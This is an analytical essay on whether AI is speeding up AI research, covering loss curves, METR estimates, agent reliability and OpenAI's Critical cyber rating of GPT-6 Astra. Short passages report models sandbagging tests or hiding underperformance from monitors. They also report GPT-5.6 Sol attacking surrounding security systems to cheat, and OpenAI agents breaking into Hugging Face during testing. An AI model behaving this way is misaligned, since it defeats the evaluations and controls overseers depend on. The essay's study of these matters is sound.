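Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. The rate of progress is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Once a system supplies most of the effort itself, every improvement increases optimization power. Progress speeds up only if recalcitrance grows more slowly than optimization power.

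AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments. Outsiders can't easily tell how much sooner this gets them a better model, because the companies keep most of the relevant data secret. OpenAI published some of it in November 2026.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and note the probability *p* that it assigns to "chocolate". They do the same for each of the *N* tokens in a test text, take natural logarithms and average:

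loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of 0. A loss of *L* means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−*L*). Loss is also called log-perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that it is the best guide to the overall course of AI progress. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

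| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, analysed the record two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

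### Why the loss might have fallen faster

The factor of seven is so large partly because progress in the earlier period was so slow. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. That is nearly as much as the fitted line falls in four years. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. So some of the rapid progress in 2026 only returned to a level that OpenAI had already reached with a bigger model.

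A commenter called gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the default explanation for the faster fall in loss in 2026 should be that OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied a backlog of human ideas and used computing power that it hadn't been able to exploit before. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. From GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell by an average of only about 0.04 a year, roughly a quarter of the 2026 rate. If gw is right, the decline should slow once the backlog runs out.

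More computing power alone wouldn't normally produce an acceleration, because it has diminishing returns. For example, in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic trained models with 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ calculations and measured their loss on private code. Each tenfold increase lowered the loss by less than the one before (0.024, then 0.020, then 0.008 bits per byte). A company that steadily multiplied its computing power would therefore expect its loss to fall more and more slowly. But a sudden jump in computing power after two years of delay could still make the loss fall steeply for a while.

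Better methods and data can lower the loss without more computing power. Magic reports matching the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the calculations. Patel and Han (2026) studied where such savings come from in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on every combination of yearly training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12.0 times more efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. They used at most 10¹⁹ calculations, a hundred-thousandth of Magic's largest run, so the relative gains from data and recipes may be different at OpenAI. But better training text could still explain a large fall in loss.

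The choice of test text matters too. If OpenAI put more code into its training data, loss on code would fall faster than loss on history or chemistry. If earlier models wrote some of the test code, later models trained on similar AI-written code would also predict it more accurately. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI acknowledges having little test text. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is an artifact of the measurement, but doubts that it is.

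A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens could also have hidden earlier progress. GPT-4o introduced longer tokens, so the same text contains fewer of them. If a model predicts the same text equally well with 5% fewer tokens, its loss per token rises from 0.91 to about 0.96. This would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed its tokens again. Magic's measure, bits per byte, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the length of tokens.

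AI may still have contributed, since some of OpenAI's "better methods" may have come from its models. But the curve would look much the same if people had done all the research, so it is weak evidence about whether AI sped up the work.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write useful code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

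The bend in OpenAI's curve doesn't appear in either of two broader capability indexes, Epoch AI's ECI and METR's MCI. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes, to explain the gap, that models differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better answers. Until somebody tests this, a sevenfold acceleration in loss shouldn't be read as a sevenfold acceleration in ability.

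### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which AISI also uses for hacking. METR's version is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Researchers estimate the human time for each task, then fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

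P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and β is how sharply success falls on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%. If β is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon will succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 10 hours. A time horizon is therefore not a length of time for which anyone can leave a model to work unsupervised.

A METR researcher writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which would give somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Doubling every four months, the rate in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), would give about 40 hours. Both figures are extrapolations,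 and long horizons are hard to measure directly because someone has to establish how long the tasks take people. For its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the original ones.

The update also tested judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit the "growing chasm" that Kapoor and colleagues see between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended tasks. This matters because choosing what to test is a large part of AI research, and a model that writes code ten times faster may still choose a worthless experiment.

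A more direct test is to have AI improve an actual training method. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people and AI agents compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Its record lists who contributed each improvement, but *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* cautions that a model may have read about an idea in its training data, that failed attempts don't appear in the record, and that a method that works on a model with 124 million parameters may not work on a model thousands of times larger.

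### Asking developers, and timing them

Surveys of staff are quick but unreliable. Anthropic reported that the employees who used Claude most estimated a median speed-up of two times and a mean of more than three. METR's 2025 trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. It randomly allowed or forbade AI help on 246 tasks by 16 experienced software developers. Afterwards, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them by 19%. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also gives the 19% figure.

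The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, so its lasting lesson is about self-reports. METR tried to repeat the experiment but ran into two problems, described in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Developers kept some work out of the study because they expected AI to speed it up, which biases the result against AI. Many had also started running several agents at once. A developer with three agents, each taking twice as long per task as the developer would alone, finishes 1.5 times as many tasks per hour, but timing any one task shows a slowdown. METR is changing the design and exploring alternatives. In one, described in METR's *Notes*, a researcher analysed 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on the gain.

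Company output is easier to count but hard to interpret. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher gets done. The size of the gain depends heavily on how useful the extra code is. Eight times the code would double a researcher's output if output grew with the cube root of the amount of code, but would raise it by only 41% if output grew with the sixth root.

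### Did AI double Anthropic's speed?

The most important estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

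Outsiders can't check this properly. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, offers an alternative explanation. OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. AI coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's progress didn't double in speed until late 2025. If reasoning training gave each company a single doubling, and Anthropic's came later, AI research assistance may explain little of the speedup.

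The timing is a problem for this theory too, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, months before its progress sped up. But Anthropic may have taken that long to use the method on a large scale. Another commenter, dprkay (2026), found in *dprkay's Shortform* that METR's published data also fit a one-time jump with Claude Mythos, a larger model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, which is a substantial acceleration but less than a doubling.

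Epoch AI's analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, links the earlier speed-up to reasoning models. Three of its four measures accelerated around the time those models appeared, but the fourth showed no acceleration. It consists of unusual machine-learning problems that models get five attempts to solve without outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on that kind of work.

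Popst, in a comment on a forecasting model, suggests that companies are scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. Suppose reinforcement learning costs 1 unit and the rest of training costs 99. Scaling up reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total cost by only 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the total by a further 83%, and a third makes it more than five times as expensive. Progress could therefore be very fast while scaling is cheap and then slow down, even if AI never helped with the research.

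METR's researchers saw evidence these critics haven't seen, so their judgment deserves some weight. AI is probably already speeding up research at Anthropic, but the published data don't show by how much.

### The part that stays slow

Even extremely fast AI can't speed up work that it doesn't do. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *s* times faster, the whole goes

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

times faster. When AI makes 80% of the work 10 times faster, the result is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Faster AI can't raise this above 5, because the remaining 20% takes as long as ever.

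| Share of work that AI speeds up | That part goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once the automated part of a job is very fast, automating another part helps more than making the first part even faster. The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the slow part stays the same size.

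Computing power is the main limit on the speed of AI research. Suppose a company takes six months to produce a model. Its largest training run might take three and a half of those months, according to outside estimates that gw cites. If AI does everything else ten times faster, the total falls to 3.75 months, so progress is only 1.6 times faster. Smaller experiments also need chips, so a thousand AI researchers with good ideas would still have to wait to test them.

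But AI can reduce the computing power that experiments need. If it finds a method that needs a tenth of the calculations, the same training run takes about 11 days. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz says that such efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. A better researcher can also get more from each experiment, as in the engine example. So computing power limits progress at any given moment, but AI can raise that limit. Even a limit of a fivefold speedup is not reassuring, since a year's progress would take about ten weeks.

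### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects AI to overcome these limits soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development.

The AI Futures Project's views have changed quickly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast an easier milestone, the Automated Coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little further change. In November, the project's forecasters were persuaded mainly by the estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

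The doubts about that estimate therefore apply to the forecast too. If most of Anthropic's acceleration came from reasoning training or a larger model, the main reason for the November change is much weaker. Even if METR is right about the cause, the forecast still depends on the speed-up continuing to grow as computing power becomes scarcer. That could happen, since many of the other capabilities have improved sharply within a year, but a single doubling isn't enough evidence that it will.

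### Temporary or self-sustaining?

Bostrom's formula gives a way to tell whether the gaps between generations of AI will shrink or grow. Suppose each generation makes research *s* times as fast, while the next equally large improvement takes *d* times as much research. Each gap is then *d*/*s* times the previous one. If *s* is 1.5 and *d* is 1.2, the factor is 0.8, and an initial gap of six months shrinks to 4.8 months, then 3.8, then 3.1. If *d* is 1.8 instead, the factor is 1.2, and the gap grows to 7.2 months, then 8.6.

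A burst of progress from extra chips or a backlog of ideas could shorten the first gap in either case. Researchers would have to follow several generations and account for growth in staff and computing power. These measurements would help most:

| Measurement | Temporary speed-up | Self-sustaining speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on varied text, plotted against computing power | Bigger runs explain most of the fall, or efficiency improves once and levels off | The same loss needs less computing power each time, and the savings come faster |
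| Time between equal gains in capability | Shortens once, then stops shortening | Keeps shortening without faster growth in staff or chips |
| Source of the improvements | A backlog of human ideas, or one new training method | Increasingly, ideas from recent models |
| Advantage of research teams with the newest model over teams with the previous one | Stays the same or shrinks with each generation | Grows with each generation |

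Raschka has asked for a plot of the losses of OpenAI's models against the computing power used to train them. This would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs, but not whether people or AI had improved the methods.

Comparing teams comes closest to isolating the model's effect on research. A company could randomly assign 40 research projects to its newest model or the previous one, give each project the same number of chips, and measure how much computing power the resulting methods saved in a larger training run. It would have to keep the teams from sharing ideas until the end. Half of the projects would also go without the company's best model for months, which a company in a race won't readily accept. Using only small projects would slow its research less, and it could let an auditor such as METR publish the difference between the two groups without revealing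 the methods.

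## What capability tests miss

AI has refuted a conjecture that stood for 27 years, yet several leading models fail when asked how many of the coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming. Most tests of the six capabilities record a system's result on one try, or its best result from several. They don't measure whether it gets trivial steps right every time, which a long plan also requires.

### Humanity's First Exam

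The mug question comes from a Google test that Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built from 544 questions that people find easy. The questions form 136 families of four, and all four require the same reasoning. Kelly and colleagues gave them to 18 models and distinguished two kinds of performance:

- Best performance, which they call the capability ceiling: the model needs only one success in four tries.
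- Dependable performance, which they call the reliability floor: the model has to answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries, or 16 answers in total.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, and that their best performance was 100%. Their dependable performance averaged only 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, although it completed about twice as many freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index.

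Even rare mistakes sharply lower the strict score. If a model gets a question right in five tries out of six, only a third of the possible sets of four tries contain no mistake. With a single-try score of 97.8%, Astra would pass about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶) if its mistakes fell at random across the exam. It passed more than that, so its mistakes must cluster in a few families, while it is almost perfectly dependable on the rest.

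Kelly and colleagues chose the questions to expose failures. They identified 23 basic skills from embarrassing AI mistakes that people had posted on social media, then wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. Because of this selection, the exam's scores don't estimate how often a model fails in everyday use. Two of the five models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which might have helped OpenAI's newer models a little.

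People did worse on the exam than its name suggests. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models. If their mistakes fell at random, they would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. People's mistakes are probably easier to catch with a second look, but a single attempt can't show that.

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the exam's 544 questions include an image. Visual perception caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. An agent is probably more dependable than the overall score implies when it works mainly with text and code, and less dependable when it has to inspect something like a floor plan.

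Capability tests measure only part of what makes an agent dependable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists four parts of reliability: behaving the same way each time, coping with changed conditions, recognizing when failure is likely, and keeping failures from doing serious harm. An agent that behaves inconsistently could still be useful if it asked for help when it was likely to fail.

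### How small errors add up

As with the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, an agent that completes each step with probability *p* will complete an *n*-step plan with probability *pⁿ*, if its failures are independent and it can't correct them. At 99% per step, a 100-step plan succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the longest plan that succeeds with probability *s*:

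*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

If every step of a plan must succeed and failures are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a plan of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a plan of about 693 steps. This tenfold increase in feasible plan length comes from an improvement that looks negligible on a test of single steps.

Real agents can fix some of their mistakes. If an agent notices and repairs a share *r* of them before they do any damage, the chance of success becomes

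(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))*ⁿ*

| Success per step | Mistakes repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | None | 90% | 37% |

An agent that repairs 90% of its mistakes does as well as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. How many an agent can repair depends on the work. A programmer's mistake often makes a test fail, and a hacker knows at once that a password didn't work. But miscounting objects produces no error message, and a threat sent to a rival government can't be taken back. If 5% of mistakes are irreversible, an agent with 99% success per step will complete a 1,000-step plan only about 61% of the time, even if it fixes all the others.

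Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named one word per turn and had the models keep a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The researchers then varied the number of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse the models did on turn 100. Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem, so it may matter less for current agents.

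Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data on software and research tasks roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need. Under this formula, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time. An agent that completes 40-hour tasks half the time would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes, about a seventieth as long. Researchers disagree about how well the formula describes real work.

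People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where the prediction is about 6%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data may mix people of different ability.

The constant rate doesn't fit AI agents perfectly either. If the rate were constant, tasks an agent completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they were only a sixth to a quarter as long. Ord has since concluded that an agent's risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on.

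*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish that an agent becomes steadier as it works, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of half of all tasks, and a 50% chance for the other half. It will complete 70% of one-hour tasks. If the hourly risk were the same for every task, it would complete 24% of four-hour tasks, but it actually completes 36% because it still finishes many of the easier ones. The agent seems to become steadier as it works, although its risk within any given task never changes. Running each task several times helps to separate the two explanations, because an agent will succeed or fail more consistently on the same task if the differences lie in the tasks.

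Zhao also tested two open models on problems whose steps software could check one by one. When a problem had twice as many steps, the models made more mistakes even on the first steps, which were the same in the short and long versions. The biggest reason seemed to be the longer lists of data in the prompt. Multiplying the success rates of steps tested in isolation could therefore overestimate how often an agent will finish a long plan.

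How easily someone can check a system's results largely determines whether its best performance or its dependability matters more. A system that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, and if it can recognize the success, it can discard the failures. OpenAI's AI solved fewer than 10% of the mathematical problems it attempted in October, and the failures did no harm. A leader in a nuclear crisis needs dependable decisions because bad ones can't be discarded.

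### Ability that a test doesn't reveal

Tests can also make a system look weaker than it is. A success proves that the system can do the task at least sometimes, but a system that fails might succeed under different conditions. It might even succeed under the same conditions if given more attempts. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

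Capability tests most often miss abilities because of weak elicitation. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't carry out four steps in a single turn without writing out its reasoning, while R1, a version of the same model trained to reason first, carried out more than 100. In the simplified game of Risk, telling a group of models to deceive when necessary raised their win rate by about half. Humanity's First Exam also has this limitation because the models had no tools. An agent that could enlarge part of a picture, or write a program to count the objects in it, might be more dependable than the model alone.

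Tight time or token limits also hide ability. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones as it neared its token limit. Testers can check for this by plotting the success rate against the budget. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is too low. A flat line is better evidence of a real limit, although different tools might still overcome it.

A model could also do badly on purpose, for example because it expects a high score to lead to tighter restrictions. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. It would be a warning sign if a model wrote excellent software but couldn't find a simple security flaw in it. Testers could then train the model on a few worked examples and see whether its score jumps. Neither result would be conclusive, because a model that lacked the skill might learn it from the examples, and one hiding the skill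 might resist the training.

### Scoring answers that people can't judge

Another difficulty is that a system can be so good that nobody can tell whether its answers are right. This happened long ago in chess. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) that people can easily see whether a chess program won, even though they can't judge its individual moves.

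Testers can judge outcomes and ignore the reasoning. Proof checkers do something similar for mathematics, and testers can score a forecast once they know whether the event happened. But the outcome has to reflect the skill being tested. An agent that doubled its money on one reckless bet may be a poor forecaster. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which introduces a forecasting test, warns that trading profits depend on timing, bet size and willingness to take risks as well as on accurate forecasting.

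Contests remain useful after models have beaten a fixed test such as Zero Energy, because opponents can keep improving. In the Elo system, which chess players use, a player with rating *A* should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

against a player with rating *B*, counting a draw as half a win. A 200-point lead predicts a score of 76%, and a 400-point lead predicts 91%. Testers can therefore compare a system with people indirectly. If it leads a weaker program by 200 points, and that program leads the best human by 200, the formula predicts that the system would score 91% against the human.

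But this prediction assumes that strength is a single quantity, and an unfamiliar opponent may find a weakness that the usual ones never exploited. Fluri and colleagues cite research in which Go programs that play far better than people lost to simple strategies designed to exploit them. Tests of strategy and hacking should therefore include some opponents trained specifically to beat the system under test.

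Fluri and colleagues proposed consistency checks for individual decisions that nobody can verify. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives a lower chance, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, although the check doesn't reveal which.

A program that plays chess far better than any human can evidently still make mistakes that a beginner would recognize. Researchers tested whether one such program, Leela Chess Zero, gives equivalent positions the same evaluation. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns can't change who is winning, but in rare cases it changed Leela's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%. A search designed to find these errors turned up as many as nine times more than random sampling did.

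Passing the checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never contradicts itself, but its forecasts are useless. Improving one kind of consistency also may not improve the others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large contradictions between its answers to the two fell from 10.9% of pairs to 2.9%, but large contradictions between its answers to different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

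*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) later found that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. Consistency could therefore give an early indication of how good long-range forecasts are, such as ForecastBench's ten-year ones. But the correlation might disappear if developers trained their models to pass the consistency checks.

Testers can also compare several systems. If two systems disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions, they must have made at least 30 mistakes between them, so they can't both be more than 85% accurate. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) develops this kind of reasoning. The method works only for factual questions with a limited number of possible answers, so testers can't use it to grade a business plan. It also doesn't reveal a mistake when both systems give the same wrong answer.

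The table matches the methods to Bostrom's six capabilities.

| Capability | Outcomes to measure | Useful contest | Use for consistency checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategizing | Forecasts that have come due | Games and negotiations with changing opponents | Forecasts that are years from resolving |
| Social manipulation | What people do afterwards | Rival persuaders with the same listener | Little |
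| Economic productivity | Profit over many separate decisions | Firms competing for the same customers | Sales and cost forecasts |
| Technology research | Proofs, and devices that work | Rival designs for the same target | Calculations that no specialist can repeat |
| Hacking | Control of a network | Attackers against active defenders | Little |
| Intelligence amplification | Computing power saved for the same result | Research teams using different models | Predictions about experiments too costly to run |

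Outcomes are the best evidence of skill at hacking, technology research and intelligence amplification, where success usually leaves something that other people can test. Contests matter more for assessing strategizing, because luck can make a good plan fail or a bad one succeed. Consistency checks are of little use for assessing social manipulation, because a persuader could tell two people opposite things and convince them both.

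## Which capabilities companies and regulators test for

AI companies use capability thresholds to decide how to respond to test results. A threshold is a level of ability at which a company requires stronger safeguards. This section focuses on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) because in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach the framework's top level.

### How a threshold works

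OpenAI starts with a threat model, a description of how an AI could help cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It then identifies the abilities that would make such harm much more likely and chooses tests for them. It tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it could significantly worsen an existing danger, and it must have adequate safeguards before release. A model is Critical if it could create an unprecedented danger, and it must have safeguards during development as well.

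| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant in 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

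The fivefold speed-up is a demanding condition, since METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was a factor of about two.

OpenAI judges a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and its help with research against a 2024 baseline. These baselines are fixed, whereas Bostrom defines a superpower by comparing an agent with everyone else today, including their AI. OpenAI can therefore rate a model Critical when it is nowhere near having a superpower, and the model stays Critical even if defenders catch up.

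Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the level in question. The results often conflict. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 56% on a set of virology questions where a strong expert would get about 31%, but only 41% on a test of laboratory protocols where the expert figure was 54%. On a third test, of hands-on knowledge, it scored 63% against a threshold of 80%, but it refused many of the questions, and counting every refusal as correct raised its score to 90%. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs this evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

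Some tests are only weak evidence of whether a model has reached a threshold. In one, models look for the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the indicative threshold for High self-improvement. With so few bugs, its true success rate could be from about 63% to 88%. The High threshold itself is about how much the model helps the whole company, which depends on many things besides debugging.

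### How Astra came to be rated Critical

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and released the model two days later.

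The most important evidence came from a test in which OpenAI's own security experts had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and well protected. The experts monitored Astra for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. That version turned out to lack some of the official release's defences, so the experts asked Astra to adapt its attack to the release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

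The case for Critical was good but not conclusive, because two products aren't "many" critical systems and the outside testers at Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI was right to apply the rating anyway, since a test can easily miss an ability and wrongly rating this model High could have done great harm. AISI's Zero Energy results, published three months later, further support the rating.

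The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of Critical models until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, noted at the time that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what those safeguards would be. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but when it announced Astra's rating, it still linked to the April 2025 version.

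In August, OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules and continued work that did. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models. That pause was partly because of Astra and partly because other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

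OpenAI was therefore writing the detailed rules for a Critical model while it had one waiting for release. This is bad timing, because a company with a finished product has a strong incentive to judge its safeguards sufficient.

Because of the rating, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated the computers it ran on, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. For outside users, automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that seems unauthorized. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to offer them later to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack, compared with 92% for the Daybreak Blue version.

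These measures address both people who misuse Astra and Astra itself. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did, which is somewhat reassuring about Astra's propensity to cheat. But when OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on capability tests, it could do so without the monitors noticing. If a model can hide its abilities, every threshold becomes less reliable. OpenAI's framework recommends better elicitation, or else assuming the highest score the model might be capable of.

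### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included persuasion. Its Critical threshold, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was roughly the ability to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The 2025 version dropped persuasion because, OpenAI said, many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole and the risks don't fit its criteria for severe harm. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would instead restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate influence operations.

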